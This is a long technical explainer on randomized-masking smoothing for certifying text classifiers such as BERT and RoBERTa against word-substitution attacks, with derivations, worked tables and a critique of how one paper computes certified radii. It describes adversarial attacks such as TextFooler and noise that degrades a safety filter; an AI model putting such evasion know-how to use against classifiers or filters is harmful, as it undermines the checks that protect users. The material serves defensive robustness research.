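# Training and denoising base classifiers for masked and perturbed text in certified robustness

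## How random masking gives a text classifier a guarantee

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Research on certified robustness looks for ways to prove that no small change to a given text can alter its label. For large language models, the most practical way to get such a proof is randomized smoothing, in which a model classifies many randomly damaged copies of the text and the most common label becomes the answer. The damage usually consists of replacing words with the placeholder [MASK].

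Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe a sentiment classifier, built on the widely used language model BERT, that labels the sentence "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive. Replacing "intact" with "untouched" changes the label to negative, although the meaning is nearly the same. Odd capitals and typing errors ("tendePness", "inTact") have the same effect. Researchers call such altered texts adversarial examples and have written programs that search for them. One of these, TextFooler, swaps important words for near-synonyms until the label changes. On film-review sentences, it cut the accuracy of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, from 94.3% to 5.4%.

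Training a classifier on examples from known attacks helps against those attacks, but often not against stronger ones that appear later. It is also impossible to test every alteration. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the eight-word sentence above has about 240,000 variants that differ in one word and about 25 billion that differ in two. A guarantee has to cover all of them. It is expressed as a number d for a particular text, meaning that the label stays the same if an attacker replaces any d words with any others, including synonyms, misspellings or nonsense.

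### One prediction, step by step

The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier is an ordinary model that labels one damaged copy at a time. The smoothed classifier is the whole voting procedure around it, and it returns the label that the base classifier gives most often over random copies. The guarantee belongs to the smoothed classifier only. In the version that Zeng and colleagues named RanMASK, a prediction runs as follows:

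1. The operator fixes a mask rate ρ, the share of words to hide. A text of h words then keeps k = h − ρh of them, rounded to a whole number.
2. The procedure draws k positions at random, with every set of k positions equally likely, and replaces the words at all other positions with [MASK].
3. The base classifier labels the resulting copy.
4. The procedure repeats the draw many times, counts the labels and returns the most frequent one.

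An attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". At a mask rate of 40%, each masked copy of the altered text keeps three of its five words. One copy reads "I [MASK] like [MASK] movie" and another "I truly [MASK] this [MASK]". In Zeng and colleagues' illustration, the base classifier labels five such copies positive, negative, positive, neutral and positive, so the smoothed classifier outputs "positive" with three votes out of five. The procedure treats every input alike because nobody can know in advance whether a text has been tampered with.

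The most important quantity below is the vote share p, the probability that the base classifier gives the correct label on a random masked copy of one text. The five votes above are a crude estimate of p.

### Why the votes cannot move far

An attacker changes words without knowing which positions will be masked. If a masked copy hides every changed word, it is identical to the copy that the original text would produce with the same positions masked, so the base classifier gives both the same label. The attack can therefore change the labels only of copies that still show a changed word.

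The sentence about tenderness has only eight words, so we can count every possible masked copy. Suppose each copy keeps two words, a mask rate of 75%. There are 28 ways to choose the two words, and any given word appears in seven of them. An attacker who replaces one word therefore leaves 21 copies unchanged. Suppose the base classifier labels 26 of the 28 original copies correctly. Replacing one word can flip at most seven of those votes, which leaves at least 19, more than half, so replacing any single word cannot change the label. If the attacker replaces two words, at least one of them appears in 13 copies, which could leave only 13 correct votes, less than half. The certified radius, the largest number of changed words for which the guarantee holds, is therefore 1.

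If the base classifier had labelled all 28 copies correctly, 15 correct votes would have survived any two-word change, and the radius would have been 2. A single mislabelled copy reduces the radius to 1. With three changed words, 18 of the 28 copies contain at least one of them, so no base classifier could earn a radius of 3 for this sentence at this mask rate by this count.

The count is pessimistic because it treats every copy in which a changed word remains visible as mislabeled. Zeng and colleagues observe that, in practice, a copy showing only some of the changed words often still gets the right label. In return, the argument applies to any base classifier, however it works or was trained, as long as its label depends on the original text only through the masked copy.

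The idea came from image classification. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, blanked out ("ablated") all but a small random set of pixels in each copy of an image. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 pixels per copy. The smoothed classifier was right on 96.7% of test images, and for at least half of all test images, no change to eight or fewer pixels could alter the correct answer. With only five pixels kept, accuracy fell to about 32%. With 100 kept, accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the median guarantee shrank to four pixels because a changed pixel appeared in many more copies. Choosing the mask rate therefore involves a tradeoff between accuracy and the size of the guarantee, as it does in all the work on text.

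Levine and Feizi also compared blanking pixels with overwriting them with random values, the noise used in a concurrent paper by Lee and colleagues. On MNIST, the median guarantee was eight pixels with blanking and four with random values. With blanking, the base classifier can tell which pixels are original, but it cannot distinguish random values from real data. Levine and Feizi calculated that, when roughly a tenth of the values are kept in an image of the size common in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a blanked copy carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original and a randomly overwritten one about 51,000. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is not true of real photographs, but the direction of the difference fits the experiments.

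The method needed two adjustments for text. Texts vary in length, unlike the images in a dataset, which usually have a fixed size, so Zeng and colleagues set a masking rate instead of the number of pixels that Levine and Feizi had set. To represent a missing word, they could use [MASK], because BERT and RoBERTa were already trained to predict the words hidden behind it.

### Estimating the vote share

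Twenty-eight copies are easy to enumerate, but a 40-word text with half its words masked has about 138 billion possible copies, so in practice the procedure uses a random sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) set out a routine for images with random noise added to every pixel, and later work adopted it. The routine first uses a small sample, only to guess the winning label, and then a larger, independent sample to estimate how often the base classifier gives that label. Zeng and colleagues draw 1,000 copies for the first step and 5,000 for the second.

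The procedure uses the second sample to compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the vote share, because the raw fraction of correct votes could by chance overstate the vote share and therefore the certified radius. The bound is the smallest vote share at which the probability of getting at least as many correct votes as observed is more than a small value α. Whatever the true vote share is, the bound exceeds it in at most a fraction α of repeated runs.

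If 4,500 of 5,000 copies receive the correct label and α is 5%, the bound is about 0.893, compared with the observed 0.9. With 90 correct out of 100, it drops to about 0.836, so the small sample alone can reduce the number of certified words. Even if all 5,000 copies receive the correct label, the bound is only 0.9994. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the bound is somewhat lower than necessary, most noticeably when nearly all votes agree, and constructs a tighter randomized version.

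The guarantee is therefore statistical. Zeng and colleagues set α at 5%, much looser than the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used with 100,000 samples per image. After computing the bound, the procedure tries d = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops when the worst case no longer leaves a majority. The last value that passes is the text's certified radius.

A radius describes one text, so comparing methods requires a measure that covers a whole test set. Certified accuracy at d is the share of test texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least d. Suppose the classifier mislabels two of five test texts and certifies the other three at radii of 1, 2 and 3. Its certified accuracy is then 60% at one word, 40% at two and 20% at three. Many papers also report the median radius, ranking misclassified texts below all others, which is 1 in this example. All these figures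 are lower bounds on robustness. Levine and Feizi's digit classifier had a median guarantee of eight pixels, but the attack they ran against it needed to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed.

### Other kinds of noise

Masking is one of several kinds of random noise, and each gives a different guarantee. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word at random with one of up to 100 words of similar meaning. Its guarantee can hold even if an attacker changes every word of the text, but only if the attacker takes each replacement from a synonym table that the defender knows beforehand. The guarantee does not cover misspellings such as "fo0tba1l" or synonyms missing from that table.

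A masking guarantee covers only substitutions, and as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED*, an attacker who inserts a single word voids it. Randomly deleting words instead of masking them gives a guarantee against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method for malware detection, and *CERT-ED* applied it to text with many possible labels. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since longer texts can usually spare a larger share of their words.

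Random replacement, the text counterpart of overwriting pixels, substitutes arbitrary vocabulary words for the originals. Its weakness, which Levine and Feizi also found in images, is that the base classifier is not told which words are original. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines noise on words with noise on pixels to certify safety filters that judge an image and its text together.

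### Two datasets that recur

Most experiments with masking use the same two collections of labelled text. One, AG News, has four topic labels: world, sports, business, and science and technology. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) describes how it was built from the titles and short descriptions of news articles, with 120,000 texts for training and 7,600 for testing. The texts are divided evenly among the topics, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. They average about 40 words; *CERT-ED* reports 37.8 and *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports 44.1.

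SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews that human annotators marked as positive or negative. The full sentences that researchers certify average about 20 words. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an average of 20, and *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports 19.3 over 9,613 texts. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* reports 9.4 for a version with 68,000 items, probably because it includes the sentence fragments in the larger training set.

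Masking affects topic classification on AG News and sentiment classification on SST-2 differently. At a mask rate of 90%, a typical AG News copy still shows four words and a typical SST-2 copy shows two. Many words in a news text can indicate its topic. For example, a team name, a score and a league each point to sports. Sentiment may depend on one word. Zeng and colleagues imagine a review whose only positive word is "love". Once the mask rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain that word, and the base classifier sees only neutral words in them.

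The proportion of masked copies that expose a changed word depends only on the length of the text, the mask rate and the number of changes, while the model determines the vote share. Cohen and colleagues remark that the smoothed classifier will be robust if the base classifier works well under noise. This is difficult for large language models. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that smoothing such a model directly often gives a small radius, because the model has not been trained to do its task on masked text. The guarantee depends on the noise, so an engineer has to leave the noise as it is and help the model label more of the noisy copies correctly.

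## How accuracy on masked text sets the certified radius

Counting the copies that show a changed word works for a text of any length. The overlap probability Δ is the chance that a random masked copy still shows at least one changed word. The certified radius is the largest number of changed words for which the vote share p exceeds Δ by more than one half.

### The condition for a certified text

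Suppose a text has h words, each masked copy leaves k of them visible, and an attacker replaces d of them. The symbol C(h, k) stands for the number of different sets of k words in a text of h words, so it is also the number of possible masked copies. A copy that hides every changed word must take all its visible words from the h − d unchanged ones, and there are C(h − d, k) such copies. Every other copy shows a changed word, which gives

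Δ(d) = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

For two changes to the eight-word sentence about tenderness, the formula gives 13/28, or about 0.46, which matches the earlier count of copies. Which words the attacker changes doesn't affect the result, because every set of visible positions is equally likely.

Levine and Feizi proved that an attack can change any label's vote share by at most Δ(d). Let p and p′ be the correct label's vote shares on the original and altered text. Copies that hide every changed word contribute equally to p and p′. The remaining copies are a share Δ(d) of the total, so they contribute at most Δ(d) to p and, at worst, nothing to p′. Therefore p′ is at least p − Δ(d).

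The correct label is certain to win if it keeps more than half of the votes. The text is therefore safe against any change to d words when

p − Δ(d) > 0.5.

In practice, the procedure uses the lower confidence bound from the sampled copies in place of p.

This test is as pessimistic as the earlier count. Delattre and colleagues note that such bounds are the tightest possible from the vote share alone, although the worst-case classifier they allow for may be far worse than any real one. Zeng and colleagues subtract somewhat less than Δ, using a correction factor, β, which the next section covers along with their results. The figures below use the full Δ.

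### A 40-word text with four words visible

At a mask rate of 90%, a 40-word text, about the average length in AG News, has four visible words. There are 91,390 ways to choose them. The table gives the number of masked copies that hide every changed word, the resulting overlap probability, and the vote share that the base classifier must exceed.

| Changed words d | Copies that hide all of them | Δ(d) | Vote share must exceed |
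|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,251 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 73,815 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 66,045 | 0.277 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 58,905 | 0.355 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 52,360 | 0.427 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 46,376 | 0.493 | 0.993 |
| 7 | 40,920 | 0.552 | impossible |

A vote share of 0.80 certifies three words, and 0.93 certifies five. No model can certify seven words, because more than half of the copies would then show a changed word, and the test counts all of those copies as lost votes. A text with a vote share of 0.55 gets the right label but has a radius of zero.

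Each additional certified word requires a slightly smaller increase in vote share than the one before. The first requires a vote share ten percentage points above a bare majority, while the sixth requires only six and a half points more than the fifth, because many of the copies that show a sixth changed word already show one of the other five. The same improvement in the base classifier therefore tends to add more certified words when the vote share is already high. Raising the vote share from 0.70 to 0.80 adds one certified word, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds two. An improvement that crosses no threshold, such as one from 0.86 to 0.92, adds none.

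Zhang and colleagues apply the same condition to large language models and express the radius as a percentage of the text's words, so a radius of three words in a 40-word text is 7.5%.

Certified accuracy depends on the vote share of each text, so two base classifiers with the same average accuracy on masked copies can have different certified accuracy. For example, suppose classifiers A and B both label 80% of masked copies correctly across a test set of 40-word texts. Classifier A has a vote share of 0.80 on every text, and it certifies all of them against changes to three words but none against changes to four. Classifier B has a vote share of 0.95 on half of the texts and 0.65 on the other half. It certifies only half of the texts against changes to three words, but it certifies that same half against changes to five. Which classifier is better depends on how many words an attacker is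 likely to change.

With more than two labels, requiring an outright majority is stricter than necessary. Levine and Feizi give an alternative condition, p − Δ > q + Δ, where q is the vote share of the runner-up. Suppose the votes on a news text are 55% for sports and 15% for each of the other three topics. The majority condition certifies nothing, because 0.55 is below the required 0.60. The alternative certifies two words, because the gap of 0.40 between sports and the runner-up is larger than 2Δ = 2 × 0.192 = 0.384. However, the alternative requires estimating bounds for all the labels at once, which Levine and Feizi warn can add considerable error when there are many labels. Zeng and colleagues use the majority condition for text.

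### What the mask rate allows

For a single changed word, the ratio C(h − 1, k) / C(h, k) equals (h − k)/h, which is the mask rate ρ, so Δ(1) = 1 − ρ. A guarantee against one changed word therefore requires a vote share above 1.5 − ρ. Since no vote share can exceed 1, no base classifier can provide a guarantee at a mask rate of 50% or less, however accurate it is. With half of the words masked, each word appears in half of the copies, so an attacker who changes one word could control half of the votes.

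Zeng and colleagues' correction factor cannot lower this floor. With the factor included, the left side of the condition becomes the share of copies that both hide the changed word and receive the right label, which cannot exceed ρ, the share that hide the word. Their results nevertheless list a median radius of one word at several mask rates between 20% and 50%. This is probably because their printed algorithm raises d by one after every successful test and then returns d, which is the first value that fails rather than the last that passes. The algorithm therefore gives a radius of 1 to a text that passes only at d = 0.

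Masking more words raises the limit quickly. The next table repeats the calculation for a 40-word text at six mask rates.

| Mask rate | Visible words | Vote share needed for 1 word | Vote share needed for 3 words | Most words any model can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 60% | 16 | 0.900 | impossible | 1 |
| 70% | 12 | 0.800 | impossible | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.700 | 0.998 | 3 |
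| 90% | 4 | 0.600 | 0.777 | 6 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.550 | 0.646 | 11 |

The vote share falls as the mask rate rises, and the table shows how large a fall an engineer can accept. Raising the mask rate from 90% to 95% lowers the vote share required for a three-word guarantee by 13 percentage points. A text whose vote share starts just above the old requirement keeps the guarantee if its share falls by less than 13 points, and the guarantee may then extend to more words. The text loses the three-word guarantee if its share falls further.

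At a fixed mask rate ρ, a longer text barely raises the limit on the certified radius. The chance that a copy hides all d changed words is close to ρ^d whatever the length, so at a 90% mask rate the limit is six words for both a 40-word text and a 200-word text. Length helps only if the base classifier is accurate with a smaller share of the text visible. If four visible words are enough to identify the topic of a 200-word article, the mask rate can rise to 98%, which raises the limit to 31 words.

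Very short texts are harder to certify. Zeng and colleagues note that a two-word text can never pass the test, because masking one word leaves the other visible and each word appears in half of the copies. A three-word text with one visible word needs a vote share above 0.83 for a radius of 1. They found no texts shorter than five words in the AG News and SST-2 test sets, so these cases have little effect on the published results.

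The conflict between accuracy and the limit on the radius is especially clear in experiments on images. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) gives results for MNIST digits with a guarantee against any change to 25 pixels. The last column below applies the condition p − Δ > 0.5 to each setting.

| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 25 pixels | Vote share needed |
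|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.4% | 7.6% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 75.0% | 5.4% | 0.78 |
| 15 | 86.3% | 4.3% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 90.4% | 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 25 | 93.2% | 0% | impossible |

Accuracy almost triples from the first row to the last, while certified accuracy falls to zero. With five visible pixels, certification requires only a modest vote share, but the classifier seldom recognises the digit. It usually recognises the digit when 25 pixels are visible, but then no vote share would be high enough for certification.

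The 50% floor applies to majority voting, but a safety filter can use another rule. Delattre and colleagues certify only that unsafe content stays flagged, not that "safe" verdicts hold. Their filter flags an input when the share of noisy copies labelled unsafe exceeds 0.0046%, so after an attack the share has to stay above almost zero instead of one half. If the noise masks each word independently with probability ρ and the attacker appends d words, the vote share before the attack has to reach about 1 − ρ^d. At a mask rate of 25%, a vote share of 0.75 is enough to certify against one added word. The drawback is that the filter flags an innocent input if as few as one noisy copy in about 22,000 is labelled unsafe.

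### Destroyed information and unfamiliar input

A base classifier can mislabel a masked copy because the visible words no longer determine the label, and no model can recover the missing information. It can also mislabel a copy that contains enough evidence because it has not learned to read text with many words missing. Training or denoising can fix this second kind of error. Both kinds lower the vote share in the same way, so an engineer cannot tell from the vote share alone how much training or denoising could help.

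Suppose two 20-word film reviews are identical except for their only opinion word, which is "love" in one and "hate" in the other. At a mask rate of 90%, two words stay visible, and the opinion word is one of them in a tenth of the masked copies. The remaining copies could have come from either review. A base classifier must give identical copies the same label, so each ambiguous copy it labels correctly for one review is labeled incorrectly for the other. If it labels half of the ambiguous copies positive, the correct label's vote share is at most 0.55 for each review, below the 0.60 that a one-word guarantee requires. If it labels all of them positive, the correct label's share can reach 1.0 for the "love" review but is at most 0.1 for the "hate" review.

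A different mask rate would not help when a review's true label depends on a single word. A one-word guarantee covers any one-word change, including replacing "love" with "hate", so certifying the correct label for one version forces the smoothed classifier to give the other version the same label, which is wrong.

Masking reduces accuracy less on news texts. Suppose 12 words of a 40-word article each reveal its topic. If each masked copy leaves four words visible, 22% of the copies show none of the 12. If the base classifier is right whenever it sees a topical word and right a quarter of the time otherwise, its vote share for the correct label is about 0.83, enough for a certified radius of three words. With 20 topical words, the vote share rises to 0.96, enough for a radius of five. With only one, it is about 0.33, and the smoothed classifier may not give the right label.

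Results by text length are consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues used TextFooler to attack their smoothed AG News classifier, which masked 90% of the words. Its accuracy under attack was 30.4% on texts of 11 to 20 words and 66.3% on texts of more than 50. On SST-2, where the classifier masked only 30% of the words, accuracy under the same attack stayed between 12.4% and 15.2% at all lengths. They attribute the difference to longer news texts containing more topical words, while longer review sentences do not contain many more sentiment words. The different masking rates make the comparison inexact, and these figures measure resistance to one attack, not certified accuracy.

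Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar input by masking every word, which leaves only the length of the text. A model should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. RoBERTa models that had learned their task only from intact text did worse. Lost information cannot explain this, since always giving the most common label requires no information about the text. RoBERTa's original training included [MASK], but at much lower mask rates, and Madsen and colleagues think such a model probably forgets the symbol while learning a task from intact text.

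They then masked half of the examples in each training batch, at rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. The resulting models matched the accuracy of always guessing the same class on fully masked text and lost no accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets, but training took about twice as many passes through the data. When they masked all the training examples instead, accuracy on intact text fell and training often became unstable.

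Fully masked text is useless for certification, so Madsen and colleagues also tested partly masked text. They compared the model's internal activations on masked test examples with its activations on held-out examples prepared like its training data. The test generally found no sign that masked text was unfamiliar to models trained with masking, but it usually did for models trained without it. One exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It has only 7,542 training examples, and they suspect that the model had too little training to forget [MASK] completely. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes a similar remedy, which made models much more robust to texts with most of the words removed by adding such copies of the texts to each training batch.

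The classifier also needs a way to tell a missing value from a real one. In Levine and Feizi's work on images, a blanked pixel could look like a black one. They therefore gave each grey pixel two numbers, its brightness and one minus its brightness, which always add up to one, and represented a missing pixel by two zeros. They also trained the base classifier with the same number of visible pixels as at test time. In text, [MASK] already marks the missing word, but the classifier still has to learn to use the words around it.

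Retraining can roughly separate the accuracy a model loses because it is unfamiliar with gaps in its input from the accuracy it loses because the missing parts held information it needed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove and Retrain, a test that deletes parts of the inputs, trains a new model from scratch on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model is used to the gaps, so the accuracy it recovers was probably lost to unfamiliarity. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) relates the accuracy still attainable after retraining to the mutual information between the remaining input and the label, which is how much the input reduces uncertainty about the label. The remaining error is only an upper estimate of the error that no model could avoid, because the retrained model may not be the best possible one.

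### What a denoiser can add

A denoiser fills in or cleans up the masked copy before it goes to the base classifier. If the denoiser's only input is that copy, the denoiser and base classifier together form a classifier of masked copies, so they cannot be more accurate than the best possible one. This holds for any number of labels and any such denoiser. Filling the gaps at random does not change the result, because the random choices have no connection with the true label.

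The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label given the visible words, which gives it the highest possible average accuracy. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two labels that no processing of the input can lower the Bayes classifier's error. Their result is a counterpart of the data processing inequality, the information theory theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

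Suppose a masked copy reads "[MASK] [MASK] this film", and half of all such copies come from positive reviews. A denoiser may turn it into "I really love this film", adding "love" because the word is likely in a film review, not because the reviewer wrote it. The base classifier will probably predict "positive" with high confidence and be wrong half of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn of this problem at high mask rates, where too few words remain for a language model to recover the original meaning.

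Levine and Feizi's proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together, with the same Δ, as long as the denoiser sees only the masked copy. A denoiser that saw the full input could restore the hidden words exactly, but after an attack it would also restore the attacker's words in copies where the mask should hide them.

A denoiser can help because real base classifiers are not the best possible ones. If a classifier was trained on intact text, any processing that makes masked text look more like the training text should improve its accuracy on masked text. Turgeman and Tirer treat this case as obvious and study a harder one, in which the classifier is trained on the same kind of data it will classify in use. They prove that, for a simple model of the data, suitable processing still lowers the error whenever the number of training examples is finite.

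Turgeman and Tirer's model has two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre in a high-dimensional space. The classifier estimates each centre from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. The processing step projects all points into fewer dimensions while keeping the distance between the true centres, and it can learn this projection from unlabelled points. With 1,000 dimensions, ten labelled examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30% on new points, which falls to about 10% after a projection to 100 dimensions. The Bayes classifier, which knows the true centres, has an error rate of 2.3% with or without the projection. The projection adds no information about the label, but it helps the first classifier by removing irrelevant variation that ten examples are too few to average out.

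Language models offer a similar opportunity, because they are trained on far more unlabelled text than any labelled dataset contains. A denoiser built from such a model may have learned that "quarterback" and "touchdown" tend to appear together, even if the base classifier was trained on few labelled articles about American football. The denoiser can therefore make evidence already in the masked copy easier to use, but it can't supply evidence that is missing. Even a good denoiser should help little if the base classifier already classifies masked text well.

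### An unprepared model on damaged text

Delattre and colleagues measured how quickly a model without any such help loses accuracy. They used LLaVA-Guard, which labels a text and an image together as safe or unsafe. They took test items from Hateful Memes, a collection of images with short captions, and kept only those that LLaVA-Guard labeled safe when given the text or the image alone, but unsafe when given both. They then gave each word a fixed probability of being replaced by a random word from the model's vocabulary. They used no masks and added no noise to the image.

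| Probability of replacing a word | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, noise on the whole text | 100% | 75.7% | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy, noise only on appended words | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 88.8% |

Accuracy starts at 100% because every item was one the filter had already flagged. Replacing a tenth of the words reduced accuracy by about a quarter, and replacing half of them left almost none. In the second row, noise affects only words added at the end, so the original caption stayed intact and the filter kept most of its accuracy. Majority voting over masked copies cannot certify robustness to a single changed word until more than half of the words are masked, so a model whose accuracy fell this fast under masking would have no guarantee.

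Random replacement may be harder on a model than masking because nothing marks the false words, but Delattre and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they removed words and image patches instead. The filter labelled an average of only 12% of the copies unsafe when half of the input was kept, and 3.3% when a tenth was kept. They attribute this to the items, whose meaning depends on a few words matching a few details of the image, so losing either removes the evidence. If they are right, the removal destroyed information, as in the review with one opinion word. Part of the loss may still be repairable, because they did not train the filter on damaged captions, and its instructions told it to answer "safe" whenever the intent was ambiguous, which it often is when a caption is missing words.

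## Fine-tuning the classifier on noisy text

Noise-augmented fine-tuning is the most direct way to prepare a model for noisy text. It applies the same noise that the smoothed classifier will use to labelled texts and keeps the original labels. RanMASK and the word-deletion methods that followed it trained their base classifiers this way.

### The training loop

Zeng and colleagues start from a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa model, which can already infer something about hidden words. They then repeat three steps:

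1. Take a batch of 32 labelled training texts.
2. Mask a share ρ of the words in each text, at random positions.
3. Compare the model's outputs with the true labels and adjust its weights by one step of gradient descent to reduce the error.

Training runs for up to 20 passes through the data, with new mask positions each time. A 40-word text has 91,390 possible copies with four visible words, and training uses at most 20 of them. The method therefore depends on the model generalising from a few masked copies to the rest. Zeng and colleagues train a separate model for each mask rate, so changing the rate requires retraining.

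The usual measure of error in the third step is the cross-entropy, −log q, where q is the probability that the model assigns to the true label. A low average loss over the masked copies of a text guarantees a minimum vote share for the true label, which a low loss on the intact text does not. Because the logarithm is concave, an average loss of 0.22 means that q averages at least e^(−0.22), or about 0.80. The base classifier can choose a wrong label only if q is at most one half, so an average of 0.80 requires a vote share of at least 0.60.

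This training method comes from image classification, where Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with the same Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) that they added at test time. SAFER adapts the method to text by replacing words with random synonyms from the defender's table and training its base classifier on the resulting texts. These texts have no gaps and keep most of their meaning, which makes them easier to classify than heavily masked ones. When Zeng and colleagues tested both methods on AG News with BERT, SAFER correctly labelled 94% to 95% of intact test texts, and RanMASK with a 90% mask rate correctly labelled 90% to 93%.

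The engineer fixes the weights before certifying a text, so fine-tuning changes only the vote share and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Accuracy at each mask rate

Zeng and colleagues computed their certificates with RoBERTa on 1,000 test texts drawn at random from each dataset. The table gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered texts.

| Mask rate | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
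| 20% | not reported | 92.4% |
| 30% | not reported | 92.4% |
| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 85.8% | not reported |

With 1,000 test texts, sampling error alone can move an accuracy near 92% by about 1.7 points in either direction, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But accuracy clearly falls as the mask rate rises. On AG News, it drops five points as the rate goes from 40% to 90%, and on SST-2 it drops by more than that between 40% and 60%.

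At a mask rate of 90%, the SST-2 classifier does no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues found it impossible to train a model at this rate, and they attribute the failure to the loss of the few words that carry the sentiment. The smoothed classifier could still beat chance if the base classifier were right whenever it saw the opinion word and guessed evenly otherwise, because the vote would then lean slightly towards the right label for every review. But the training loss doesn't force the guesses to be even. If the model labels most masked copies without the opinion word as positive, nearly every review will get a positive majority, and the smoothed classifier will be right about half of the time on a balanced test set.

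These figures describe the outcome of the vote, so they can hide large differences in vote share. Only the certified radii show how decisive the votes were, and the published radii need correcting before they can be used for this.

### How the correction factor overstates the guarantee

Zeng and colleagues use a certificate that subtracts βΔ from the vote share, rather than the full overlap probability Δ. Here β is the probability that the base classifier correctly classifies a copy of the original text that shows at least one of the positions the attacker will change.

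The reasoning behind the factor β is sound, and Zeng and colleagues give the full proof in their 2021 preprint. An attack can lower the vote share only by flipping correct votes from copies that show a changed position, and these make up βΔ of all votes. Even if it flips them all, the share is at least p − βΔ. Using the full Δ is the same as setting β to 1.

Estimating β is difficult because its value depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues choose 200 random sets of positions for each text, estimate β for each set and take the average. They find that this average is almost identical to the vote share p, and they use p in place of β in all their experiments.

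Every masked copy shows the same number of words, so every copy overlaps with the same fraction Δ of all possible sets of d positions. Averaged over those sets, the correct copies that show a changed word make up a share pΔ of all copies, so the average β equals p for any classifier. A guarantee against any change has to use the β of the most damaging set, because an attacker does not choose positions at random.

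Using the average can certify a text that is not safe. Suppose a 20-word film review has one strong opinion word, which is visible in a fifth of the copies at a mask rate of 80%. If the base classifier labels all of these copies correctly and 60% of the others, the vote share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. With β equal to p, the test gives 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544, which is above one half, so the procedure certifies the review against any one-word change. An attacker then replaces the opinion word with its opposite, and every copy in which the new word is visible gets the wrong label. The vote share falls to 0.48 and the smoothed classifier's prediction changes. The test with the full Δ would not certify the review, because it requires a vote share above 0.70.

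When β equals p, the condition becomes p(1 − Δ) > 0.5. The table compares the two conditions for a 40-word text with four visible words.

| Changed words | Vote share needed with the full Δ | Vote share needed with β = p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

The approximation adds about one word to the certified radius for vote shares in the middle of the range. At a vote share of 0.80, the radius is four words with the approximation and three without it. Any text that qualifies for a certificate has a vote share above one half, and β approaches 1 as the base classifier improves, although Zeng and colleagues describe β as far smaller than 1.

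A valid certificate could still use β if it took the largest value over all sets of positions. For five changes to a 40-word text, there are 658,008 such sets, and each would need its own confidence bound. Setting β to 1 avoids having to compute these bounds.

### An error of one word in the published radii

The printed algorithm also wrongly returns the first radius that fails, so a text that passes at four changed words and fails at five receives a radius of five instead of four.

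To check this, the next table compares the published median radii with the limit that each mask rate places on any base classifier. The limits are calculated for a 40-word text on AG News and a 20-word text on SST-2.

| Mask rate | AG News, published | AG News, limit | SST-2, published | SST-2, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | not reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | not reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
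| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | not reported | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | not reported | 2 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 4 | 4 | not reported | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | none | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 11 | not reported | 9 |

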